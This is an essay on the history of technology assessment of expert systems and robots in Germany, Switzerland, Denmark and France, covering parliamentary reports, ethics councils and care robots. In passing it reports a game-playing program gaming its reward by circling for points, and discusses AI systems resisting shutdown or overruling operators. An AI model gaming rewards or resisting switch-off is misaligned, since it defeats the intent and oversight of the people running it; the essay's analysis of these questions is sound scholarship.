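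An inquiry commission ends with the parliament that appointed it, so its members' experience is easily lost. In 1989 the Bundestag decided to make technology assessment permanent, and the following year it opened the Office of Technology Assessment (TAB, from its German initials). The applied systems analysis department of the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre won the contract to run it. Frederichs and Rader worked in that department, so their criticism of earlier assessments came from within the profession.

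### The report of 1990

The second commission's findings appeared in August 1990 in a 101-page Bundestag report, *Chancen und Risiken des Einsatzes von Expertensystemen in Produktion und Medizin* ("Opportunities and Risks of Using Expert Systems in Production and Medicine"). The commission had ordered three studies, one on medicine and two on production.

One of the production studies, edited by Hans-Jürgen Bullinger and Klaus Kornwachs, described eight real cases. Most were pioneering projects in which firms mainly wanted to prove that an expert system could be built, so they showed little about the effects of everyday use. According to Frederichs and Rader, the researchers also had too little time to use the cases systematically, even in the study that described them.

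The other production study was *Expertensysteme und industrielle Facharbeit* ("Expert Systems and Skilled Industrial Work"), by the sociologists Burkart Lutz and Manfred Moldaschl (1989). They stated that nobody yet had reasonably firm evidence about how expert systems would affect skilled workers. They wanted to mark out a "corridor" of conceivable effects while there was still time to influence them. They applied two assumptions to four imaginary cases.

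The first assumption was that firms would use expert systems to continue their existing rationalisation policies. A firm that had been breaking skilled jobs into simple steps would go on doing so, while one that relied on its workers' skill might use the same software differently. The second was that many firms would overrate the systems because of enthusiasm, pressure to adopt them and a poor understanding of what skilled workers know. Lutz and Moldaschl concluded that the greatest danger was unintended consequences, which would usually hurt the firm as well as its workers.

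In the pump case, a manager might believe the system knows everything the fitters know and replace two retiring fitters with untrained staff. If the meter then broke, the staff would keep cleaning the filter while the plant stood still, and nobody there could find the fault. The harm comes from the manager's belief, so it would occur even if the system were poor. This makes the study more robust than a forecast based on the promoters' claims. But its argument still depended on firms adopting the systems in large numbers, and four invented cases could not show whether they would.

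The commission also held a hearing on responsibility and liability, where someone objected that its studies had paid little attention to commercial developers' experience. Its final report called for further studies, especially empirical ones.

### Asking the developers

Frederichs and Rader originally wanted to study expert systems in use. They found few, and many of the users they did find regarded their system as a provisional experiment. The developers, however, were cheerful and happy to talk. In 1989 and 1990 they interviewed 16 people at 12 places: nine software and consulting firms, one industrial company that built its own systems, and two university groups. Frederichs and Rader chose the firms from a trade directory, partly by which ones they could visit on one trip.

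Only three of the firms had carried out ten or more projects. The others had done between one and four, and few of those were ready for use. Frederichs and Rader did not count the systems still running, but they cited a University of Dortmund study that had followed 14 systems in industry. Its interim report classed eight as failures, including all five that diagnosed technical faults. One of the Karlsruhe interviewees, however, had described fault diagnosis as the field where the technology was now fairly reliable.

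Eight failures out of 14 is a high rate, 57 per cent, but ordinary software was often no better. Frederichs and Rader also cited an American survey in which 75 per cent of the computer systems that developers had started work on were never finished or never used. The two figures are hard to compare, because the Dortmund researchers would have found only projects that reached a factory, and many are abandoned before then. Still, the figures suggest that some of the trouble had nothing to do with AI.

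The developers gave several reasons for missing their goals. Customers tired of the effort, employees did not accept the systems, and the goals had been too ambitious. Projects imposed by a board of directors failed for lack of people who knew the work. Computer departments disliked the newcomers, whose early systems needed special machines that did not fit in with the departments' other computers. Maintenance was another problem. XCON, the computer maker Digital Equipment's celebrated system for working out the parts each customer's order required, grew until critics called it an "unmaintainable dinosaur". By contrast, one system in the car industry was so narrow that its users soon learned what it would recommend and no longer needed it.

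The developers had also given up much of the original idea. None of them believed that their systems reproduced the way an expert solves a problem, and one dismissed collections of rules as a "swamp" that didn't work. Instead, they built models of the task meant to give equally good answers by other means. About half of them left out the explanation component, which textbooks considered essential, because a list of rules helped hardly anyone.

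Frederichs and Rader explained the optimism by concluding that customers were paying for a service as well as a program. To build the system, consultants had to find out how a department really worked, and this often revealed ways to improve it. Some projects ended early but successfully, producing a new written procedure and no software.

### The feared risks in practice

Earlier critical studies of expert systems had mainly raised the worries that experts would lose their jobs and that nobody would be responsible for the machine's decisions. The interviews with developers are a rough test of these worries, though the developers had products to sell and the researchers did not inspect any systems.

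The developers reported no lost jobs. Most customers wanted to relieve overworked experts or avoid hiring more of them, and two firms had turned down customers who hoped to do without their experts. But one developer warned that routine work contributes to an expert's knowledge, so taking it away might do damage later. None of the developers had concrete experience of what happened to people's skills.

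The evidence better supported the worry about blind trust, which Lutz and Moldaschl had built into their assumptions. Two developers estimated that their systems agreed with human experts in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, and one put the share of plainly wrong answers below 10 per cent. If that share were 5 per cent and the errors were independent, the chance of twenty sound answers in a row would be 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent, so many users would go for weeks without catching a mistake. Brittleness makes this worse because the errors are concentrated in unusual cases, and the system looks faultless in ordinary ones. One developer said that users were supposed to check the results but mostly stopped after a while.

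Most developers of expert systems considered the user responsible, because the system only supported a decision that a person made. If users stop checking the system's output, they can be blamed for decisions that nobody has reviewed. Whether a court would accept the developers' view is a question of liability law.

Workers had some influence through their representatives, who delayed three projects. In two of them, the representatives feared that employers would use the data to monitor performance, and they dropped their objections once a technical barrier or a written agreement ruled this out. In the third, the staff council vetoed a finished program because it would have allowed the employer to merge two separate units.

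### Critics inside computing

Other critics objected before it was clear how well the systems worked. The best known in Germany was Joseph Weizenbaum, who was born in Berlin in 1923, fled with his family in 1936 and became a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's own words. When a user wrote that her mother took care of her, it generated a question about who else in her family did. Weizenbaum was alarmed that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy.

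In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can. He thought that a judge or a therapist needs an understanding that comes from living a human life, and that it was wrong to subject people to a substitute. He also observed that many programmers patch a large program over years until none of them understands it. People then rely on results that nobody can explain, as almost happened with XCON.

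Two other American critics, the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, had argued that real experts do not follow rules and that expert systems would therefore never be more than competent. Their argument explains much of what the Karlsruhe developers reported, but it is weaker against neural networks. Weizenbaum's moral objection applies to learning machines as much as to rule-based ones, and the machines' success would not refute it.

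But refusing to use a machine that does the job better can leave people worse off. One of the developers whom Frederichs and Rader interviewed gave bank loans as an example. In a big city, where the clerk doesn't know the applicants, an expert system might treat them more consistently and fairly than a clerk who relies on his own theories about who repays. In a small town, the clerk may know the applicant and relevant facts about her that the system's rules don't cover. Weizenbaum could answer that refusing a loan is less serious than sending someone to prison, but then somebody has to decide which tasks are serious enough to forbid to machines.

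In 1984 computer scientists in West Germany founded FIfF, a forum for peace and social responsibility in which Weizenbaum also took part. The United States had just begun to station missiles there that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Commanders would have very little time to question a computer's warning, and such warnings were sometimes false. In June 1980 a faulty chip had caused American displays to show a Soviet attack. Officers found no sign of it on their other instruments and stood down.

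FIfF's concern shows why the failure of so many expert systems is only partly reassuring. Frederichs and Rader thought it possible, though far from certain, that the market was forcing AI in a more sensible direction, since customers stop paying for programs that don't work. The market can't weed out a system for fighting a nuclear war in this way, because the system would get its first full test only in such a war.

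In East Germany, Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski of the Humboldt University in Berlin reached a similar conclusion from biology. He argued that living beings create new information and meaning, while a computer only transforms signs. He concluded that people had to remain the highest authority in any system that combined them with computers. His premise resembles Ruyer's and is open to the same objection. The conclusion also suited a state that officially regarded working people as the makers of history. That does not make it wrong, but workers had few means of insisting on it in a country without free trade unions.

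### The engineers' symposium

In 1989 the German research ministry urged technical associations to discuss the consequences of AI, especially expert systems. The association of German engineers, the VDI, took up the subject, and the ministry paid for a project by the VDI's committee on AI. The committee had about 20 members, roughly half from engineering and half from the humanities. The VDI's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (1994) records the symposium in Bonn on 10 and 11 September 1992 where they presented their work.

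The committee asked what AI researchers assumed about human beings. It rarely found an explicit answer, apart from the familiar comparison of the brain with a computer. Its members could not agree on what information is, according to the minutes because of deep philosophical differences rather than misunderstandings. Ruyer and Günther had disagreed about the same concept forty years earlier.

The committee's most practical question was how new experts will develop if AI automates the work through which people gain experience. This goes further than the usual fear of job losses, since an employer could keep every expert and still have no one to replace them later. In the example of the pump, the fitter who notices the dead needle has spent years on simple faults. If a system handles all the simple faults, the next fitter will meet only the hard ones, without that preparation. The question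 applies to any kind of AI, whether or not it uses rules, and becomes more pressing as systems improve.

### Promoters' claims and later caution

Frederichs and Rader reviewed fourteen assessments of expert systems and found that many had started from the promoters' projections because the assessors lacked systems to study. The assessors worked out in detail what would happen if machines could store and process expert knowledge. Critics did this as well as enthusiasts, since a warning that experts will lose their jobs assumes that the machine can do those jobs.

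Some of the early studies had interviewed developers, but this was not enough to correct the mistake. When Frederichs and Rader asked an open question about why customers ordered a system, only four interviewees mentioned preserving knowledge, using it better or relieving the people who had it. When they then read out a list of possible motives, interviewees in ten of the twelve interviews said that "better availability of expert knowledge" mattered often or almost always. The researchers suspected that the familiar phrase had triggered a habitual response. An assessor who took such answers at face value would have mistaken the promoters' own language for evidence.

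Rammert defended early assessment by arguing that a warning can be useful while a technology is still easy to change. That is true, but it is very hard to verify for expert systems, because it was for commercial reasons that most of the feared effects never appeared. Frederichs and Rader warned that assessors who dwell on visions nobody can realise may lose credibility and miss less spectacular developments that are just as risky. Their example was the movement of AI methods into ordinary business software, where no one would think to look for them.

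It is unclear whether the disappointment made later assessors wary of long-range claims. Frederichs and Rader recommended more caution, but a recommendation by two researchers does not show that a profession changed its habits. VDI still put two lectures on "future visions" of AI in the programme of the 1992 symposium, which suggests otherwise. The Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), written by a project group of a new parliamentary commission on AI, said that a sound empirical survey of AI's effects on work was still lacking. This caution came from a lack of data thirty years later and may have had nothing to do with expert systems. Assessments of robots from the years between are better evidence.

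Cautious forecasts based on present practice can also be wrong. Frederichs and Rader concluded that AI's best commercial prospects lay in careful work on individual cases rather than in mass production, because ready-made tools kept failing on the details of real jobs. This was a fair inference for rule-based systems, but general-purpose language models, which learn from huge amounts of text instead of interviews with experts, have since become mass products. Some of the firms Frederichs and Rader visited were already working on neural networks.

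## Technology assessment of robots

In the late 1990s German assessors turned from expert systems to robots, and this time engineers worked with lawyers and philosophers. The Europäische Akademie, a research institute in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, assembled a group of eight, including the AI researcher Thomas Christaller, the roboticist Gerd Hirzinger, the philosopher Dieter Sturma and the health economist Karl Lauterbach, later Germany's health minister. In 2001 the group published *Robotik. Perspektiven für menschliches Handeln in der zukünftigen Gesellschaft* ("Robotics: Prospects for Human Action in the Society of the Future"). Michael Decker, who led the project, developed its ideas over the next two decades.

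Decker (2007) recalls in *Angewandte interdisziplinäre Forschung in der Technikfolgenabschätzung* that Germany had no political debate about robots in the mid-1990s. The institute chose its own subjects, and no politician had asked for the study. To keep the group small, Decker ranked the disciplines by relevance. An AI researcher became a full member, an expert in comparative law wrote a separate study, and the question of connecting robots to human nerves was covered only in a guest session. Outside experts criticised the work near the start and again midway. The institute deliberately left out the public because it wanted to establish what people can reasonably be asked to accept, rather than what they do accept. But specialists can't find out by argument how frail patients feel about a robot at the bedside.

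### Three grades of autonomy

The group defined robots as "sensorimotor machines" that extend the human ability to act and combine mechanical and electronic parts, sensors and computer control. An automatic garage door also fits this description, so the group added that robots have a wider range of movement and behaviour than other machines. Decker, Dillmann and colleagues (2011), in *Service robotics*, point out that a modern car or airliner is also a robot under this expanded definition. The definition assumes, as Ruyer did, that a human purpose lies behind every machine, so it has no obvious place for a robot that pursues something nobody wanted, except as a malfunctioning one.

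The group then distinguished three grades of autonomy, which Decker (2017), in *Im Wettbewerb mit Robotern*, quotes in full.

1. Technical autonomy is the ability of a complex machine to control its own actions within a certain range of movement. A lawnmower that steers itself round a garden has it.

2. Personal autonomy is the ability to adopt attitudes and act spontaneously, for reasons, in ways that nobody can predict in principle. The reasons need not be moral or even sensible. A typical case is a life plan, which involves wishes about one's own wishes.

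3. Ideal autonomy would belong to people who acted only on moral principles that they had given themselves, so that all their actions fitted together. The group's models were Rousseau's social contract and Kant's kingdom of ends.

Machines can have only technical autonomy in this scheme, and the group reserved the other kinds for persons. The distinction depends on acting for reasons. It can't depend on unpredictability because, as Decker noted, the developer of a learning robot cannot predict its actions once it has left the factory.

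Decker (2022), in *Robotik in allen Lebenslagen*, added the practical argument that nobody should want to build a service robot with interests of its own, because it would sooner or later refuse to serve. He also thought that autonomous machines are not inventive, because they only calculate within limits that somebody has set. A person without a bottle opener, by contrast, may open the bottle with a folding ruler.

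The second claim is doubtful, because technical autonomy is enough to produce, on a harmless scale, the kind of failure that worried Bostrom. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to collect points in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and outscored human players without finishing the race. It had no interests and no life plan, yet it used a means that its designers had not intended.

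### Who decides, and who pays

The study recommended that governments promote robots that work where people can't, such as in the deep sea or in space. Its recommendations on control mainly concern machines that share a space with people. Decker translates the most important one in a chapter of *Robotics in Germany and Japan* (Funk and Irrgang, 2014). People must keep the power to set the aims. They can take responsibility for a robot only if they can understand, predict and influence it. If a robot has any leeway to decide, the people involved should know this and give their explicit or implicit consent. In medical treatment and care, a refusal should count as a veto.

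The group also recommended treating learning robots separately from other robots. If a robot's faulty arm hurts somebody, the manufacturer is the obvious party to sue, but if the cause is something the robot learned in its owner's kitchen, the manufacturer may blame the owner, who is not a robotics expert and may not know what the robot has learned. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004.

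The two recommendations are in tension. A robot that keeps learning after its sale becomes more useful partly by doing things nobody specified, which also makes it harder to predict. The group could have resolved this by limiting what a robot may learn, for example by letting it learn the layout of a flat but not how hard to grip. Implicit consent is also a weak safeguard, because a passenger who meets a cleaning robot in a railway station can hardly refuse its presence except by leaving.

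### May a robot replace a nurse?

The project had begun with a question from the institute's director, Carl Friedrich Gethmann, about whether robots can replace human beings. To make the question answerable, Decker asked it about one task at a time and from several points of view. A robot vacuum cleaner meets the technical standard if it cleans the floor without damaging the furniture or making too much noise. A window-cleaning robot makes economic sense above a certain area of glass. There may also be legal and ethical objections to using a robot for a task, and Decker and colleagues later added psychological ones.

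One of Decker's examples is a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. In a home where 20 residents each need tablets three times a day, for example, a robot could make the rounds.

The technical question is whether the robot can do the job at least as well as a nurse. Suppose the robot makes a mistake with one dose in 200 and a nurse with one in 100. Over the year's 21,900 doses, that is about 110 mistakes instead of 219. But the nurse may notice that a resident is slurring her speech and call a doctor, although nobody listed this as part of giving out tablets. The comparison is fair only if the requirements include everything the nurse achieves during the visit.

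Each visit takes a nurse three minutes, and all the visits in the home take three hours a day. At €25 an hour, they cost €27,375 a year. If the robot costs €20,000 a year, the home saves €7,375.

The lawyer asks who is liable if the robot hands over the wrong tablet. If the robot has learned that one resident is more cooperative after coffee and so delays her heart medicine, the care home and the manufacturer may each blame the other.

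The ethical difficulty arises when a resident says no. A nurse may scold her, and Decker asks whether she would accept scolding from a machine. Under the 2001 recommendation she can also refuse the robot altogether. A nurse then has to visit her, which costs €1,369 a year for each resident who refuses. The home still saves €531 if five residents refuse, but it loses €838 if six do, so it has a motive to discourage the sixth from using her veto. Decker drew attention to this connection by insisting that the economic calculation include the cost of the veto.

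The psychologist asks what work remains for the staff. If the robot takes all the easy visits, nurses spend their rounds with the residents who are confused or angry.

In this case, the sensible answer is that the robot may carry the tablets, while a nurse deals with refusals and sees every resident at some point in the day. The test is useful because it leads to a specific answer like this instead of a general verdict on robots in care. But it can miss the combined effect of many replacements. A home might give robots the tablets, then the meals, then the night rounds, each for good reasons, until a resident hardly sees anyone. The managers and ministers in Alfvén's story give up their powers in much the same way. The test would have to be applied again to the resident's whole day, and somebody would need the authority to give a task back to staff.

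### The Swiss study of care robots

TA-SWISS, Switzerland's centre for technology assessment, consulted the people concerned in its study of robots in care and healthcare. For *Robotik in Betreuung und Gesundheitsversorgung*, Becker, Scheermesser and colleagues (2013) searched the literature, analysed political and economic trends, and held focus groups with professional carers and lay people. They condensed the results into ten theses for a workshop with experts in fields from engineering to law. They then wrote three scenarios for 2025, which differ in how actively the state intervenes.

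The devices were mostly prototypes and fell into three groups: training machines and mobility aids, machines that relieve carers or stand in for an absent person, and companions such as Paro, a robotic seal. People's misgivings grew with the autonomy of the device. They had few objections to a machine that trains a weak arm but many to one that acts by itself around patients. Some people, though, preferred a robot's help with embarrassing tasks such as using the toilet.

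The researchers found no conclusive evidence that care robots save money. Whether they do also depends on whose costs are counted. A lifting robot may be a bad investment for a nursing home but save the country the cost of treating nurses' back problems and replacing nurses who leave.

Becker and colleagues wrote that decisions in health care cannot and must not be handed over to autonomous devices. They argued that carers often decide under time pressure and have to know when to depart from a rule, and that no algorithm could determine this for them. This argument is close to the Dreyfus brothers' objection to expert systems, and it is equally weak when applied to machines that learn. The claim that decisions must not be handed over needs a moral argument like Weizenbaum's.

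The study's practical proposals hold up better. Anyone using a self-steering device in a public place should be able to trigger its emergency stop. A robot nanny should work only if an adult regularly touches it or enters a code, so that parents can't leave a child alone with it. The study also found a gap in Swiss law, which required an ethics committee to review research on diseases but not trials of service robots, even if patients took part. The study recommended clarifying liability and protecting people who cannot consent. The Danish ethics council was also concerned about this group in its opinion on social robots. In all these proposals, losing control means that a user can't stop a machine or a patient can't refuse one.

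Becker and colleagues had fewer women, and fewer old people already in need of care, in their focus groups than they wanted. They also gave up a planned international survey of experts, and many of the Swiss experts they consulted instead were new to the subject. Their main finding about misgivings is more reliable than these weaknesses suggest, because earlier studies elsewhere had found the same.

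### The French report of 2017

The deputies and senators who make up France's parliamentary technology office, OPECST, write its reports themselves. In March 2017 the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot presented *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence"), which the Senate's economic affairs committee had requested. They consulted researchers and companies and made fifteen recommendations.

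Unlike the German and Swiss studies, the report directly addressed the idea that machines might escape human control altogether. It treated the singularity, the supposed result of Good's intelligence explosion, as speculation. De Ganay and Gillot warned against tight legal limits on research in their first recommendation, and called for vigilance about spectacular and alarmist uses of the idea of artificial intelligence in their last. For the systems of the day, they wanted safe, transparent and fair algorithms, a charter for AI and robotics, and a national institute to lead public debate on the ethics.

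Their priorities were reasonable, because unfair and opaque algorithms were already affecting people. But a warning can be both alarmist and correct, and advice on how to discuss a danger is not an estimate of its size. Transparent algorithms would also help with more capable machines, if engineers knew how to make them transparent. Three months after the report, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Developers still can't fully explain how these models behave.

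### Studying the promise

Some assessors looked for a way to deal with distant technologies without predicting them. John Grin and Armin Grunwald edited *Vision Assessment* in 2000, and Grunwald, who took over the Bundestag's technology assessment office in 2002, developed the method. In this method, a vision is a picture of a distant technological future, such as a robot in every home. It can attract money and students, or frighten voters, even if it never comes true.

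The assessor first separates the vision's factual claims from its claims about what is desirable, and identifies who is promoting it. The assessor then examines how much knowledge supports the vision and the values underlying it, and compares it with other possible futures so that people can debate it openly. In later work, Grunwald focused less on whether a vision was plausible and more on what it revealed about present hopes, fears and interests.

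Humanoid robots are a good subject for this method. Decker lists three reasons engineers give for building them: a human shape suits stairs and door handles, building them teaches us about ourselves, and people have always dreamed of doing so. He quotes a 2004 Japanese paper that begins "The humanoid robot has always been our dream" and then deals only with technical questions. A vision assessor would notice that the word "our" lets the engineers avoid saying who wants such a robot and why.

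Becker and colleagues made similar observations, which matter whether or not care robots work. They noted that developers sometimes seemed to use the ageing population to justify their projects, and that reports about care robots reinforced a picture of old age as mere helplessness.

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher in Darmstadt, attacked a common way of arguing about distant technologies in *If and Then* (2007). The argument is that if a certain technology becomes possible, we will face a grave moral problem, so we should start work on it now. This drops the "if" and treats a mere possibility as something that demands a response. Suppose the technology has a 1 per cent chance of arriving and would then cause harm in half of all cases. The chance of harm is 0.5 per cent, but people who have forgotten the "if" argue as though it were 50 per cent. Nordmann added that moral attention is scarce,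 so thinking about implausible futures takes time away from problems that already exist.

Rebecca Roache, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, replied to Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that avoiding speculation would leave new science without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important moral questions. She argued that people should attend to whatever matters most, whether or not it is speculative. A sufficiently large harm may deserve attention even if its probability is only 0.5 per cent, although Nordmann could question how that probability was estimated.

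Another objection is that assessors who study visions for their present effects cannot warn of something new. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war in 1932 and conceived of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. A vision assessor at the time could have written an excellent study of Wells's influence on physicists without discovering that a bomb was possible, because that required asking whether the vision was true.

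Szilard's case also suggests how to limit speculation. He could tell physicists to look for an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs. A speculation with a specific mechanism and a test deserves more attention than one that only describes a frightening result. The claim that AI systems will resist being switched off meets this standard, since researchers can test it on existing systems. Assessors can do both kinds of work, and researchers from Karlsruhe and Fribourg reviewed papers on existential risk in 2026.

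### Hands and words

The people who assessed robots were warier of promoters than the early assessors of expert systems had been. Becker and colleagues wrote that it would be dishonest to forecast what would be technically possible by 2025. But they did predict that a humanoid robot able to take over general care from people would very probably still not be feasible by then, and they were right.

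Other expectations of care robots were too high. In a 2017 lecture, Decker quoted researchers who complained that years of work on technology for old people's homes had produced few products that anyone bought. He described a dementia project that took a different approach, starting with ten days of silent observation in the care home before engineers proposed any device.

In 2011 Decker and colleagues reported predictions that service robots, meaning those outside manufacturing, would have an impact similar to that of industrial robots. Measured by sales, this was nearly correct. Decker's 2022 essay gives 2019 sales of $11.2 billion for service robots and $13.8 billion for industrial robots. But medicine, mainly surgery, made up 47 per cent of service robot sales, and logistics about 43 per cent. Surgeons steer their robots by remote control, and companies can arrange a warehouse to suit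 its machines. Researchers were still hoping for a market in care for old and disabled people, who live in rooms not designed for robots.

Researchers expected too little of machine learning. The 2001 group observed that robots had between 20 and 40 patterns of behaviour, and that nobody had a convincing idea of how to reach thousands or millions. Training large networks on examples has since provided a convincing method, though progress has been faster in language than in physical manipulation. In a 2019 book that Decker reviews, the roboticist Jochen Steil judged that general intelligence in robots could not be achieved in the foreseeable future. Within four years, language models could discuss almost any subject, write programs and pass professional examinations, and engineers were connecting them to robots.

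Economists made a similar mistake about jobs. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne placed most transport workers at high risk of automation and treated creative work as hard to automate. By the end of 2022 programs were writing essays and producing illustrations, while people still drove nearly all lorries.

The 2001 definition had made this harder to foresee because it required mechanical parts and so excluded programs without a body, which improved fastest. An assessor would have learned more about how much machines would soon decide from these programs than from the robot delivering tablets.

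## Ethics councils, citizens' panels and surveys

The German group that graded robots' autonomy in 2001 deliberately left out the public, whereas Denmark's Council of Ethics (Det Etiske Råd), which has advised politicians since 1987, began with a public debate. The debate opened in autumn 2007, with a website, films and meetings across the country, and was about machines that come very close to human bodies and feelings. The council adopted two opinions in November 2009, one on social robots and one on cyborg technology, and published them in 2010.

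### Care and pretence

Det Etiske Råd's *Sociale robotter* ("Social Robots", 2010) is about machines that work only if people form an emotional or social bond with them. The best-known example in Denmark was Paro, a robotic seal that a few nursing homes introduced in 2007. It squeaks as if pleased or displeased when somebody strokes or talks to it, and it calms some people with dementia because they can look after it.

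The Council mostly favoured such robots, provided they supplemented human contact and never replaced it. Machines could spare people embarrassing help with washing, spare staff some heavy work and leave more time for conversation. But the Council also noted that tenderness and conversation often arise because somebody needs help with washing or getting about, so if a machine does the washing, the carer may have no reason to come. It therefore wanted people who need care to choose largely for themselves between human and mechanical help, and to be represented wherever a home decides to introduce robots.

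The Council warned that homes short of money or staff would be tempted to use the machines as substitutes, even if they meant no harm. Public funding increased the temptation. The state had set aside three billion kroner for labour-saving technology, and *Service robots boost Danish welfare* (2012), on the robotics news site Robohub, reports that nursing homes had bought 110 Paros, mainly with public money. The aim of saving labour conflicted with the Council's condition that robots only supplement care. With Paro the conflict was mild, because in Danish trials residents with dementia rarely stayed interested in it unless staff helped them. An automatic bath would save hours of work, so a home would find it much harder to keep to the condition.

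Paro is also designed to seem as if it has feelings. The Council saw a continuum between play, in which the user knows that the robot is a machine, and deception, in which the user doesn't. It accepted even deception if the person benefited, but wanted carers to keep checking that the person's dignity was respected, for example that other residents had not begun to treat her like a child. Some people feel that it is undignified in itself to offer a simulated relationship to someone who can't see through it. The Council described this unease but did not consider it decisive.

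Robot toys raise a further worry even when nobody is deceived. Research on Aibo, Sony's robot dog, had found that owners responded to it as if it had a mental life but did not think they owed it any care. Children who grow up with such toys might come to expect affection from friends without obligations of their own. The Aibo research did not show that owners treated people any worse, and the Council had no clear answer to the worry. It suggested that legislators watch the market for children's robots and regulate it if necessary.

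### Responsibility without full control

The Council expected household robots to learn new tasks from their owners. It imagined a robot that is told to pick up an object and instead grips the arm of a person standing where the object usually is. The manufacturer did not program this action, and the owner did not intend it.

Andreas Matthias would have called this a responsibility gap, but the Council denied that responsibility requires full control. Parents are to some extent responsible for what their children do, and factory owners for accidents they could not have foreseen or prevented. These examples show that the law can always make somebody pay, but not that anyone deserves blame, which is the harder part of Matthias's problem.

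The Council wanted strict limits on robots' physical abilities because nobody can foresee everything a robot will learn. It also wanted extra rules for robots used by people with dementia, who may teach them inconsistently. Physical limits are a good safeguard because they work without anyone understanding the robot's program. A weak enough gripper can't break an arm, whatever the robot has learned. But a robot too weak to hurt a resident may also be too weak to lift her out of bed, and limits on strength don't restrict a program that can move money.

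For privacy reasons, the Council also recommended giving social robots as little access as possible to outside information systems. A robot could record its owner's medicines, visitors and trips to the toilet. The Council suggested that such information should leave the robot only when the owner sends it manually. This barrier would also limit the harm a badly trained robot could do elsewhere, though the Council did not mention this. It admitted that a robot would be much more useful with a good connection, so owners would probably want to remove the barrier.

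### Two frameworks for cyborgs

Det Etiske Råd's *Cyborg teknologi* (2010) ("Cyborg Technology") discusses devices that connect the nervous system to computers. In 2004, researchers in California recorded a monkey's brain signals while it played a simple computer game with a joystick. They then took the joystick away, and within minutes the monkey was playing by thought alone. A year later, a paralysed man with a plate of 100 tiny electrodes in his brain learned to move a cursor almost as well as with a mouse.

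All the members welcomed such devices for disabled people. They disagreed about devices for healthy people who might want a better memory or infrared vision, so they offered politicians two frameworks.

Under the looser framework, adults could buy enhancements much as they buy cosmetic surgery, if the risks were reasonable and the devices did not infringe other people's freedom or privacy. Its supporters argued that people should decide for themselves how to use new technology. They thought inequality was not a new objection, because people already differ in intelligence and in what they can spend on education. They also expected prices to fall, as mobile phone prices had.

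The stricter framework would allow implants only to treat illness or replace a missing function, and this limit would apply to private clinics as well as public hospitals. Its supporters argued that people tolerate one another's weaknesses partly because nobody chooses the abilities they are born with. If better hearts were for sale, others might tell a heart patient that he should have bought one in time. They also argued that the rich would get the best devices first, and that people who could read thoughts or inhabit several bodies might seem so alien that others would lose sympathy for them.

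The looser framework depends on free choice, but its supporters noted that a memory implant would be an advantage in the job market. If most applicants have one, the rest may need one too, whether they want it or not. Falling prices would make this pressure worse. The stricter framework is hard to apply at the boundary between treatment and enhancement. Doctors already used deep-brain electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease and were testing them for depression, and it may be a short step from treating depression to lifting an ordinary low mood. The framework would also prevent a market only in Denmark, so people could still buy implants abroad.

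### Taking over and switching off

In France, an alliance of computing research organisations set up an ethics commission, CERNA, in 2012. CERNA's *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* ("Ethics of Robotics Research", 2014) addresses researchers rather than governments or care homes. It covers three areas: robots' autonomy and decision-making, their imitation of living beings and emotional contact with people, and their use in repairing or enhancing the human body. On imitation, CERNA asked researchers to consider whether a robot needs to look human. On enhancement, it wanted any changes to the body to be reversible.

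In its advice on autonomy, CERNA considers the robot and the person together. A drone may fly itself while its operator interprets the pictures, so it makes little sense to ask how autonomous the drone is as a whole. For each function, the designer has to decide who is in control at a given moment and who can take over from whom.

A person who is allowed to take over from a machine also needs time to do so. If a self-driving car at 130 km/h alerts its driver to a situation it can't handle, and the driver needs ten seconds to understand what is happening, the car travels 361 metres in that time. Handing control to the machine is no easier, and CERNA asked on what objective grounds a robot might overrule an operator who is overworked, stressed or upset.

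It also told researchers to ensure that a robot never takes decisions without its operator's knowledge. It told them to expect operators to trust the machine too much and feel less responsible for what it does, and to build in records of its behaviour from which experts, operators and users can each get an explanation they understand. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why operators need to know what a machine may do. Boeing had omitted the program that pushed the nose down from the pilots' manual, so the crew of the first aircraft to crash had never been told about it.

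CERNA then asked when a user may switch a robot off, and whether the robot may or even should prevent this. A robot carrying a patient downstairs, for example, should put her down before switching off. The rationalists expected machines to resist even if nobody had designed them to, whereas CERNA treated resistance as a function that engineers could include or leave out. That is a much easier problem to solve, but once some refusals are legitimate, users can no longer treat every refusal as a fault.

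### Vigilance instead of rules

CERNA declined to set new ethical standards because it thought they would soon be out of date. Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017), the members who had prepared the report, drew a comparison with the early days of the car, when hardly anyone could have imagined a traffic jam. Similarly, they argued, nobody yet knew what drones or self-driving vehicles would do to society. CERNA therefore wanted research institutes to set up ethics committees and scientists to reflect on each project as it went along. This resembles the "ongoing normative assessment" that Grinbaum had proposed with Dupuy.

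The argument supports revising rules often, but not doing without them. Governments have changed speed limits many times as cars and roads improved, and the older limits were still useful while they lasted. CERNA in effect set a few standards, such as the one on records. But in most of its recommendations it only tells researchers to consider a question, and a researcher who does so and then carries on as before has complied. Grinbaum and colleagues stressed that the recommendations did not restrict the freedom of research, which the parliamentary office OPECST also wanted to protect.

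A 2016 law gave the French data-protection authority, CNIL, the task of leading a public debate on the ethics of digital technology, and about 3,000 people took part in 2017. CNIL's report that December, *How Can Humans Keep the Upper Hand?*, proposed two principles. The first, loyalty, means that an algorithm should not work against the interests of its users or the wider public. The second, vigilance, means that everyone who designs or uses an algorithm should keep questioning it, because learning systems change and people easily come to trust them.

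Users of expert systems had already shown that it is hard to stay vigilant. This strengthens the case for CNIL's proposal for a national platform to audit algorithms, because auditors would do the checking as their job, rather than alongside other work as ordinary users must.

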